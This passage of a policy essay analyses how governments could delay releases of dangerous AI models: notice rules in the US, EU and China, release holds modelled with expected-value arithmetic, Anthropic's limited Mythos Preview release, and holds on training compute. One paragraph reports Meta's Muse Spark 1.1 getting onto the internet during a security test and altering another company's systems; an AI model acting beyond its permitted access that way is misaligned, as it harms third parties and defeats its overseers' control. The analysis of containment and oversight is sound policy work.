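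Within days, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported, citing WIRED, that the framework could cover open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that officials expected to make the change within months and that by frontier-level they meant models on a par with Anthropic's Mythos class and GPT-5.6.

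Kimi K3.1 Pro arguably reached that standard in October, but it is Chinese, and according to 凤凰网 the framework concerns models from American laboratories. The extension would therefore not have covered the open model that most clearly met the standard. It is also hard to tell what the framework covers now. The White House still hadn't published it in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*.

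### Whether to exempt open models

The main argument for an exemption is that reviewing an open model's safety achieves little, since users can remove the safeguards that the reviewers approved. Tech Policy Press replies that distillation and fine-tuning can also bypass the safeguards on closed models. This is true but understates the difference, because the developer of a hosted model can change its filters or ban a user afterwards.

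A review doesn't have to rely on the safeguards, because testers can check what the model does without them. This matters more for open models, since some users will certainly remove the safeguards. The ease of removing them is a good reason for reviewers not to accept them as a fix, but the model is still worth testing.

Tech Policy Press also gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's internal systems. It got out because an outside testing company had misconfigured the test environment. Meta plans to publish the weights of the model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the August exemption, choosing to publish would take the newer model out of the review, even though publication would make any dangerous skill harder to contain.

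Open developers have a stronger case when they argue about the burden of delay. Open weights let small companies adapt a model and run it privately, and a month's delay hurts a start-up more than it hurts Google. A secret framework adds to the start-up's disadvantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so the biggest companies learned the rules first.

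But the exemption may not help open developers as much as they expect. According to 凤凰网, some officials feared a double standard. If only closed models could get the government's approval, businesses might avoid open ones even when they were cheaper. They also worried that a compulsory test of up to 30 days could slow development.

A fast track would answer most of the complaint about cost. Holding back a new model does nothing to contain the listed skills if people can already download a model that is at least as good at all of them. In such cases, the authority could check the developer's test results during intake, run a few tests of its own and end the review within days. Most open models would pass this way because few set a new record for open weights. But the clause should not allow each new model to be slightly more dangerous than the last, or a series of small steps could pass without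 a full review.

### Early notice in the EU

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the compute threshold, or after it learns that the model will. Because developers plan their computing power in advance, the notice can arrive months before release. The Act's recitals describe early notice as especially important for open models because it may be harder to ensure compliance once the weights are released. Open-source developers are exempt from some documentation duties unless their model counts as posing systemic risk.

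The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, either after learning that the developer failed to report it or because the model's capabilities justify it below the compute threshold. This partly compensates for the threshold's crudeness, but for open weights it helps only if the Commission acts before publication.

A developer has to assess and reduce its model's risks, but the notification does not start a waiting period, and the developer can publish the weights without the Commission's approval. The Commission's strongest power is to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93. Before doing so, it may hold a structured dialogue with the developer and make any resulting promises legally binding. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers that do not comply.

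Recalling a hosted model would be a more orderly version of what the US government did to Fable 5, but recalling an open-weight model comes too late to reach private copies. The EU therefore gets early notice but has its clearest power over the model only later. A short waiting period between the final tests and publishing the weights would fill most of that gap.

### China's draft export controls

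China controls technology exports through a catalogue. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that companies may not export prohibited technologies at all and need a licence for restricted ones. They can export other technologies freely but must register the contract. According to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, they normally register it after signing.

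On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export controls. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposal would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, important government work or key information infrastructure. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies deploying models abroad would come under the controls if the models contained restricted technology, but foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

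This is almost the reverse of the Fable order, which cut off foreign users while the weights stayed on American servers. The Chinese approach makes more sense for containment, because a company can still end remote access later.

Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and the controls would not apply to technology that is already public. The first publication of weights containing restricted technology would presumably need a licence, while later copying would not. If the final rules work this way, they will apply at the last point when an order can still stop the model from spreading. The simplified procedure could, however, turn out to be a formality.

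Until the list is final, exporters must register certain transfers in advance, which gives the government a form of notice. But registration suits a sale with a contract and a known buyer. A company that puts weights on a public website has neither, so the final rules need to specify when it has exported something and what it must register. Public consultation ran until 15 November.

Beijing doesn't need the catalogue to stop a release. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government could do so by legal or other means, and that its officials evidently did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had discussed limits on advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options went as far as barring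 public release.

### How notice fails

Setting the threshold too high is much worse than setting it too low, which only makes harmless models wait a month. If it is too high, a dangerous open model can spread worldwide before anyone has examined it, which is the danger CNAS raises about a badly set threshold. This is a reason to prefer a low threshold with a fast track to a high threshold with a thorough review. The authority should also revise the threshold often, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power.

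Companies also can't comply reliably with a threshold they haven't seen. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry didn't know which models the US framework included. There may be good reasons to classify the test questions, but Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said there is no good reason to hide how the programme works. A public clause can state the kinds of skill it covers, the compute threshold and the duties, with only the test questions kept secret.

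Some developers will not give notice even when they know they should. A company may understate its training compute, or a group may publish weights under a false name. Heavy fines can deter a company with a reputation and money to lose, but they can't undo a release. An authority can look for hidden training runs through the companies that supply computing power, although training a small derivative may use too little to notice. Protecting employees who report a planned release would be inexpensive, and they may be the only people who know about it in time.

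The authority also needs enough testers. One team that spends 14 days on each model can test about 26 a year. If the clause covered 200 models a year, the authority would need eight teams working continuously, not counting retests. Releases also tend to cluster because companies hurry to respond to their rivals. When testers fall behind, a rule that treats silence as permission allows untested models to be released, while a rule that requires an answer makes developers wait for reasons unrelated to risk. The fast track would reduce the load, and developers could pay a fee towards the tests, as drug companies do for reviews of new medicines.

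Foreign developers are the hardest problem for an American notice requirement. Congress could require Moonshot to give 30 days' notice, but Moonshot could ignore the requirement and release its model from Beijing. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would make compliance with safety rules a condition of access to the US market for every model, open or closed. That could persuade a company that wants American business customers, but not one that gives its weights away and earns its money outside the US.

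The government where the developer is based can enforce a notice rule, so the practical answer may be for governments to warn each other. AsiaOne reports that in September the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. They could also use the channel to share test results before a release. Both have some reason to, since a model that can break into American banks can probably break into Chinese ones. Without such an arrangement, American testers usually have to wait to test a Chinese model until its developer opens access to the public.

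## Holding a release while the evidence is reviewed

A notice period must be backed by the power to impose a *release hold*, a temporary ban on publishing a model's weights or opening access to it. For open weights, a hold is the closest measure to an emergency listing that can still work, because it takes effect while the developer has the only copy.

### Why an irreversible release needs a different rule

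Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model will cause 100 units of harm. Holding its release for one month causes 1 unit of loss through lost sales and delayed benefits. The review during that month catches 80% of dangerous models, and the authority blocks those.

If the developer wants to publish the weights, the expected harm is 5% of 100, or 5. The review prevents 80% of that, so the hold reduces expected harm by 4 and causes a loss of 1.

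A hosted model is different because an authority can withdraw it when the harm begins. If the authority withdraws it after a tenth of the harm has occurred, the expected harm without a hold is only 0.5. The hold then reduces expected harm by 0.4 but still causes a loss of 1.

Rivals can also remove the justification for holding open weights. If another developer's release would cause 80% of the harm anyway, the hold can prevent only the remaining 20%. Its benefit falls from 4 to 0.8, and the hold is no longer worthwhile.

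The same formula covers all of these cases:

saving = chance of harm × size of harm × share of dangerous models caught × share of the harm that only a hold can prevent

| Case | Share only a hold can prevent | Saving | Cost | Chance of harm above which a hold pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open weights, no rival | 100% | 4 | 1 | 1.25% |
| Hosted model, withdrawn after a tenth of the harm | 10% | 0.4 | 1 | 12.5% |
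| Open weights, rival brings 80% of the harm | 20% | 0.8 | 1 | 6.25% |

The last column is the most useful in practice because nobody knows whether the real chance is 5%. An official who thinks the chance is between 2% and 10% should hold the open weights if there is no rival, and let the hosted model go ahead. The example leaves out false alarms, which add to the loss from delay. Wrongly holding a tenth of harmless models for two more months would add about 0.2.

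Economists worked out this reasoning for the environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay an irreversible choice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains their argument with the example of a forest that a country could clear for farming. Clearing it now brings a known income but can't be undone. Waiting one more period gives up some income, but the country may learn how valuable the forest is and can still clear it afterwards. A comparison of expected values that allows only "clear now" or "keep forever" leaves out this benefit of waiting.

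The *quasi-option value* is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better immediate choice. In the open-weight example, it is 3 if publishing today is better than never publishing.

Waiting has this value only if somebody learns something in the meantime, for example by testing the model. Waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where postponing controls may avoid wasted spending but lets warming continue. During a hold, a hospital might suffer an attack that the model could have helped prevent, or a start-up might run out of money.

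The OECD also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. The same is probably true of AI. An authority that doesn't know whether the harm is 10 or 1,000 will learn more from estimating the harm than from refining its theory of delay.

### Who a hold delays

A hold keeps a model from defenders as well as attackers. Commey (2026) analyses the effects mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model or using a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is public. Defenders, the many organisations and volunteers who protect software, often lack the sophisticated attackers' alternatives.

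The developer chooses among four policies. It can keep the model under controlled access, give it to selected defenders and publish later, publish it at once with safeguards, or publish it at once with minimal restrictions.

Commey assumes that a group without access has a constant chance of finding a substitute, at a rate of λ per year. Its average wait is then 1/λ years, and its chance of still having nothing after t years is e<sup>−λt</sup>. Publishing the model today therefore increases the group's expected capability at time t by:

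q × e<sup>−λt</sup>

where q is the model's usefulness to that group. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. If the model is equally useful to both, publication adds 0.39q to the attackers' expected capability after one year and 0.50q to the defenders'. With rates of 0.2 and 1.5 the result reverses, and attackers gain 3.7 times as much as defenders. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes, so they gain nearly the whole of q.

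To rank the policies, Commey adds up their effects over time:

W = ∫ e<sup>−ρt</sup> [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

W is social welfare, b is the flow of benefits, H is the expected harm, and ρ is the discount rate. I is a one-time loss, which for open weights reflects that nobody can recall the copies. H includes harm from opportunistic misuse and rises more than proportionally with the attackers' lead over defenders.

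In a simplified version of the model, the case for withholding weakens steadily as sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster, and there is often a single rate of substitution above which publication is better. But withholding is better at every rate if opportunistic misuse or the irreversible loss is severe enough, and large enough benefits from openness can justify publication even when attackers have few alternatives. Withholding is therefore most worthwhile when a release would equip many unskilled attackers, skilled attackers have no substitutes, and the worst harm would be permanent.

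Giving defenders early access helps only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the early-access window lasts τ years, the chance of this is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

The table applies the formula to Commey's baseline, then to attackers who catch up in four months on average, and finally to much faster defenders.

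| Average time defenders need | Average time attackers need | 1-month window | 3-month window | 6-month window | No end date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 18% | 42% | 60% | 72% |
| 4.8 months | 4 months | 17% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2 weeks | 4 months | 82% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

When defenders are slow and attackers catch up quickly, even an endless hold fails more than half the time. Speeding up defenders helps far more than extending the hold.

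Commey also ranked the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted publication in 6.8%. Controlled access came first in 2.5% of cases in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% in the quarter with the most. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. Wider ranges for the assumptions raised the share for controlled access to 32.3%. Commey describes all the inputs as illustrative.

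Two of the model's assumptions matter a lot for a release hold. The first is that each group finds its substitute independently, although in reality a foreign open-weight release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. The second, more important assumption is that the developer commits to its policy at the start, so nobody learns during the window whether the AI is dangerous. A well-run hold can provide that information as well as give defenders a head start, but the model measures only the head start. It leaves out the information, which is what makes a hold valuable in Arrow and Fisher's argument.

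### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic voluntarily held back Claude Mythos Preview after concluding that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, could use it for defensive work, as could more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

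Before ending the hold, Anthropic wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them first on a less capable model, and set no date for ending the hold. It also promised a public report within 90 days.

In the worked example, holding a hosted model is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 12.5%, and the example assumed 5%. Mythos Preview was also a hosted model, but Anthropic believed that nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, so it presumably thought the chance of harm was far above 12.5%.

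Defenders generally found flaws much faster than they could fix them, although Mozilla kept up. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, states that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, did less well. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

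Anthropic pointed out that many of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches. Outsiders could not check much of this. Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company released few details and expected people to trust it. The security firm VulnCheck, which considers AI tools very valuable for finding flaws, found after five months that Anthropic's published data covered a small fraction of the findings and contained discrepancies. The Firefox repairs are fairly good evidence that the hold helped some defenders. The overall benefit remains hard to estimate because a patch doesn't protect users until they install it.

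The head start was also short. About three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's simulated network attack in two of ten runs, compared with three for Mythos Preview. Schneier's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a newer version of Mythos Preview was further ahead, with six successes to GPT-5.5's three. Because GPT-5.5 was a hosted model, its release probably caused much less harm than an open-weight release would have.

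On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including power, water and healthcare providers. It also said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no developer yet had the safeguards needed for a general release. One week later, nine weeks after the hold began, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic and outside testers had first tried to break the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

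The safeguards may have been ready, but outsiders could not tell, because Anthropic had both set the condition and judged whether it was met. So when the US government suspended access three days later, the two sides had no agreed test to settle their dispute.

### Between full release and none

A hold doesn't have to keep everyone away from the model. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access that widen as a developer demonstrates safety. Some of the available tiers are:

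| Who gets access | What an authority can still control |
| --- | --- |
| The developer's staff and official testers | All use, unless someone steals the weights |
| Vetted defenders, through a hosted service | Each organisation's access |
| The public, through a hosted service with safeguards | Access and filters, but not answers already given |
| Selected researchers who receive the weights under contract | Very little once a copy leaks |
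| Anyone, with the weights of a smaller or less dangerous version | The stronger version only |

Giving out weights under contract is a weak form of containment, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model illustrates.

Developers have used several of the tiers. OpenAI first released smaller versions of GPT-2, an early language model, and published the largest version 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot also hosted Kimi K3 before publishing its weights, though as far as anyone knows it did so for commercial reasons.

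While the weights are held back, it is often best to offer hosted access to the model. The developer can earn money and ordinary customers can use the model, which reduces the losses from waiting. Testers also see how people try to misuse it. In the worked example, halving the losses from the hold would make it worthwhile even if a rival caused up to 87.5% of the harm, compared with 75% before. But the hosted service needs its own safeguards, including some protection against distillation.

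### The terms of a hold

Governments have recognised that restricting the release of weights is one of their strongest safeguards. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) finds no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. A clause should set out that procedure.

The evidence needed to start a hold can be modest, since a month's delay does less harm than an irreversible mistake. A failed test, an unfinished test in a listed area, or a credible report from the developer's staff should be enough to hold a release for 30 days. A longer hold should require a finding that the release would be dangerous.

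That finding has to specify who would be dangerous with the model, because a test in which an expert team succeeds shows little about what a lone amateur could do. Zhang proposes describing the attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time available. An authority could, for example, ask whether a competent programmer with $10,000 and two months could use the model to attack a hospital network. Testers would then know how much fine-tuning and computing power to allow themselves.

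An exit test must not require proof of safety, because every hold on a capable model would then become permanent. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. In February 2026, Anthropic similarly admitted that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

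A better exit test specifies the work in advance. Testers run the listed tests, try to restore any skill the developer has removed, and stop when they have used an agreed budget. If the model stays below the danger line, the developer may publish it. If the hold is meant to give defenders time, the test should instead measure repairs. Commey suggests milestones such as tested patches and coverage of important open-source software. The number of flaws found would be a poor milestone, because few of those reported through Glasswing were fixed in the first weeks.

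The worked example also supports setting an end date for the hold. If a model passes a review that catches 80% of dangerous models, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 5% to about 1%. A second month of review that caught 80% of the remaining danger would save about 0.8 but lose 1, so renewing the hold would need new evidence or a much better test. A clause could allow one 30-day renewal on written findings. After that, the authority would have to either permit the release or make a full decision to block it, which the developer could challenge in court.

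Some events should reopen the decision before the end date. Commey lists new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, the discovery that users are removing safeguards, and a failure to deliver promised protections. New foreign weights would usually be a reason to end the hold early.

During a hold, the weights file is unusually valuable to thieves, and its theft would have much the same effect as publication. The clause should require the developer to keep the weights on a few secured machines, log everyone who accesses them, and report any suspected theft within hours. Access to the hosted service needs protection too. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it.

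Finally, defenders need a way to use the model in an emergency. Commey proposes either letting critical organisations run a vetted copy behind their own defences, or giving identified responders a special mode in the hosted service, with logging and a later review. The special mode is safer during a hold because it creates no new copies.

### The case against holds

The industry letter of 24 July, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), mainly responded to talk of banning Chinese models, but it also asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It started with 25 signatories, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 by 2 August. The signatories admit that nobody can take back released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still think restricting releases would make people less safe.

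Their main security argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) supports this with the example of Hugging Face, which used an open-weight model to investigate a July intrusion into its systems. The incident is good evidence that the safeguards on hosted models can obstruct defenders, but weaker evidence against holds, because a hold would not have removed the older open model that Hugging Face used.

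Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years.

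Both sides could be right about different dangers. A software company can sometimes patch a flaw within weeks, so wide access to a hacking model may help defenders a lot. If a biological defence takes two years on average and attackers catch up in four months, Commey's formula gives defenders at most a 14% chance of finishing first, however long the hold lasts. The reason for a hold would then be to find out whether anyone should publish the model at all, rather than to give defenders a head start.

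The signatories also compare open weights with open-source software, which many people can inspect and improve. Brookings argues that outsiders can evaluate open models more easily, and researchers do find problems in them that a closed developer might miss or hide. However, open models differ from software when a problem has to be fixed. People who run software with a security hole have a strong reason to install the repaired version because the hole endangers them, while a criminal with a model that is too good at hacking has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

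The concern about concentrated power is harder to answer. The signatories argue that if a few companies hold the strongest models, each becomes a single point of failure and everyone else depends on it. Brookings adds that dominant companies could shape the rules to keep competitors out. Project Glasswing partly supports this concern. Anthropic chose who received the model and had admitted about 200 organisations by June. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools.

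Commey notes that a developer can profit from restricting access whether or not the restriction improves security, and can also gain from publishing too freely when the harm from misuse falls on others. An authority can reduce the influence of these incentives by publishing its criteria for early access, taking the choice of recipients away from the developer, and keeping to a firm end date. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run work like Glasswing in the longer term.

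Another objection is that governments blame a new model for dangers that already exist. In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, the founder of Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, argues that a government should block a release only with clear evidence of two things. The model must make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and blocking it must meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met that standard, though he expected one eventually would.

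This test is sensible for a long block but too strict for a short hold, because the hold is meant to collect the evidence the test requires. Zhang also points out that estimates of added risk depend on a baseline that experts often can't agree on. The baseline should be what the attacker can actually use. A hosted model is a poor baseline if its safeguards stop most criminals, because publishing an equally capable open model would still give those criminals something new.

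Amodei wants tests to settle such questions. The mandatory testing he supports would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* quotes an earlier essay, from June, in which he also argued that an authority should block or reverse the release of models that fail. Compulsory testing before release amounts to a short hold on every model it covers, so the two sides differ over the threshold, the length of the wait and who runs the tests.

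### When other countries do not join

A country that holds back its own developers can't stop foreign ones from publishing. Brookings warns that rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead in them.

How much the hold still achieves depends on when the harm would happen. In the open-weight example, the authority might block a dangerous model, only for a foreign developer to publish an equal one four months later. If the harm would have been spread evenly over two years, the block prevents only a sixth of it, or about 0.7, which is less than the loss the hold causes. But if half the harm would have fallen in those four months, before defenders had repaired the worst flaws, the block prevents 2 and the hold is worthwhile.

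A hold by one country is therefore most useful when the held model is clearly more capable than any already public. In late 2026, the open-weight models that testers found most capable at hacking were Chinese. An American hold on a weaker open model would have done almost nothing to reduce the danger from hacking, but a hold on a model several months ahead of the Chinese ones could have been valuable.

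If a hostile state already has an equivalent AI model, a hold does not limit that state. In Commey's model, withholding can still be justified, but only if the gains from keeping the capability from opportunistic attackers and avoiding permanent losses exceed what defenders give up. A hold on publication also does not address Amodei's greatest worry, that an authoritarian government will secretly train a superior model for its own army and police.

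Amodei concludes that testing has to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too. Governments could begin with a reciprocal hold, in which each delays the release of models that fail the same test. This needs less trust than many arms agreements because releases are public, so each side would soon know if the other's developers had broken the arrangement. Until such an agreement exists, a government should review its national hold within days whenever a foreign developer publishes weights of equal capability.

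## Holding the computing power

A *compute hold* is a temporary ban on using large amounts of computing power to train or run a model. A release hold, by contrast, stops one developer from publishing one file, and it loses most of its value once somebody abroad publishes an equally capable model.

Chips are more like a drug than anything else that goes into an AI model. Ansari (2026) gives three reasons in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A large training run is detectable because it needs buildings that draw a lot of power. Governments can restrict who gets the best chips, as US export rules already do. Inspectors can measure the amount of computing in arithmetic operations. Nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a file, so a company that wants twice the computing power also has to obtain more hardware.

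New chips also come from very few places. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says that the Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Scher and Barnett both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superhuman AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. MIRI wants far more than an emergency clause, but few others have worked out how to stop a computation in such detail.

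The comparison with drugs fails in one respect, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather. An authority usually wants to stop one use and allow the others, so somebody has to check what the chips are doing.

### One order for training, another for running

A training hold stops a training run before it finishes. The order goes to the developer and to the owner of the data centre, often a separate cloud company. The developer must stop the run, keep the latest saved copy of the weights (a *checkpoint*) on secured machines, and not restart the run elsewhere. The data centre's owner stops the run if the developer doesn't, and reports the developer's chip use to the authority during the hold. Inspectors can compare those reports with power and network records. The developer can later resume from the checkpoint, so a month's hold delays the run but loses little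 finished work.

A running hold applies to a model that already exists, including one whose weights are public. The order goes to companies that own large clusters of chips or rent them out. They must shut down the listed model and its known derivatives, and refuse large new jobs that would run them. An inspector checking compliance has to find out which model a cluster is running, which is harder than finding out whether it is training a model.

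Training a model is easier to stop than running one. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run afterwards.

It is hard to know when to order a training hold. The DEA could cite overdose cases when it listed the kratom opioids, but a half-trained model has harmed nobody, and Scher and colleagues concede that no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do. An authority could have testers examine checkpoints at fixed points in the run and stop the run when a checkpoint fails. By then the developer already has weights with some of the dangerous skill, probably in many copies on many machines, and Barnett calls verified deletion of weights an unsolved problem. The hold should therefore begin when a model reaches a warning level on the tests, set well below the level considered dangerous.

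### How quickly the order must come

Regulators measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. The total for a run is:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, need 7.3 days to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations at half their top speed in an 8-bit number format. At the same speed per chip, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 12 days, and 1,000 would take 117 days.

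An authority that took 51 days to act, as the DEA did over kratom, would stop the smaller cluster when it was less than halfway through. The larger one would have finished more than five weeks earlier. Early notice of planned compute would help a lot.

### Why a threshold goes stale

A training hold needs a line below which it doesn't apply, or every student with a graphics card would be covered. The usual line is a number of operations, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer of them. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the threshold that catches the same capability after t years is:

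new threshold = old threshold / r<sup>t</sup>

The best-known estimate of r is 3, from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it to calculate that a run needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median fall of about tenfold a year, within a range of twofold to 400-fold, but described its method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used only models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated a fall of between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on how the trends were combined. Its forecast for the following year was about 20-fold.

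The best current estimate is probably the one in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which weighs this literature and settles on about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This is what each rate does to a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold after one year | Threshold after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
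| 3-fold (the 2024 study) | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 20-fold (MIRI's expectation) | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 50-fold (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

After two years, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 625, which is too much uncertainty for a drafter to write a schedule of reductions into a statute.

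Part of the disagreement is about what the studies measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, a single yearly rate overstates how fast small developers catch up. But the paper's experiments were very small, and Epoch AI objects to extending the results across five orders of magnitude.

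Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can reduce the computing power needed to reproduce a capability. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher model's ability for about 3% of the teacher's training compute. An emergency listing will often concern a skill that some model already has, and a rival may be able to learn it from that model's answers. For such listings, the faster rates seem more relevant than the slow ones.

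A compute threshold can also become too low. The compute used for the largest models has doubled roughly every six months, so the EU's threshold covers more models each year, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to 10<sup>26</sup>. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to pick out only the largest models, but a clause meant to catch a fixed dangerous skill needs its threshold lowered instead.

Thresholds based on training compute also miss the ability a model can gain after training by working longer on each answer, a problem that critics such as the researcher Sara Hooker have emphasised. Ansari suggests in *Beyond Training* (2026) that a capability requiring 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers at once might require only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. He found that the EU's threshold, the revoked American one and the emerging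 British rules all ignored the compute used to run a model.

The authority could instead base the threshold on whichever model known to have the listed skill needs the least computing power, with a safety margin, and review it every three months. If the computing power needed fell tenfold each year, the threshold would have to drop by about 44% at each review.

### The draft treaty's emergency power

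A full draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes a power very close to an emergency listing. The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be physically present, and smaller runs need no permission.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body can change these thresholds immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless an executive council approves it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Thirty days is a sensible length for an emergency measure, but the veto is a weakness. If one of its own companies were about to cross the new line, either country could let the change expire by doing nothing.

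The technical body could also pause a single run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring showed worrying capabilities. The order would last until the body considered it safe to continue. Like the June order against Anthropic, it would have no end date and no test the developer could pass to get it lifted.

A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using weights that are already public, but think governments can prevent large modifications to them. The limit is aimed at further-trained models like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

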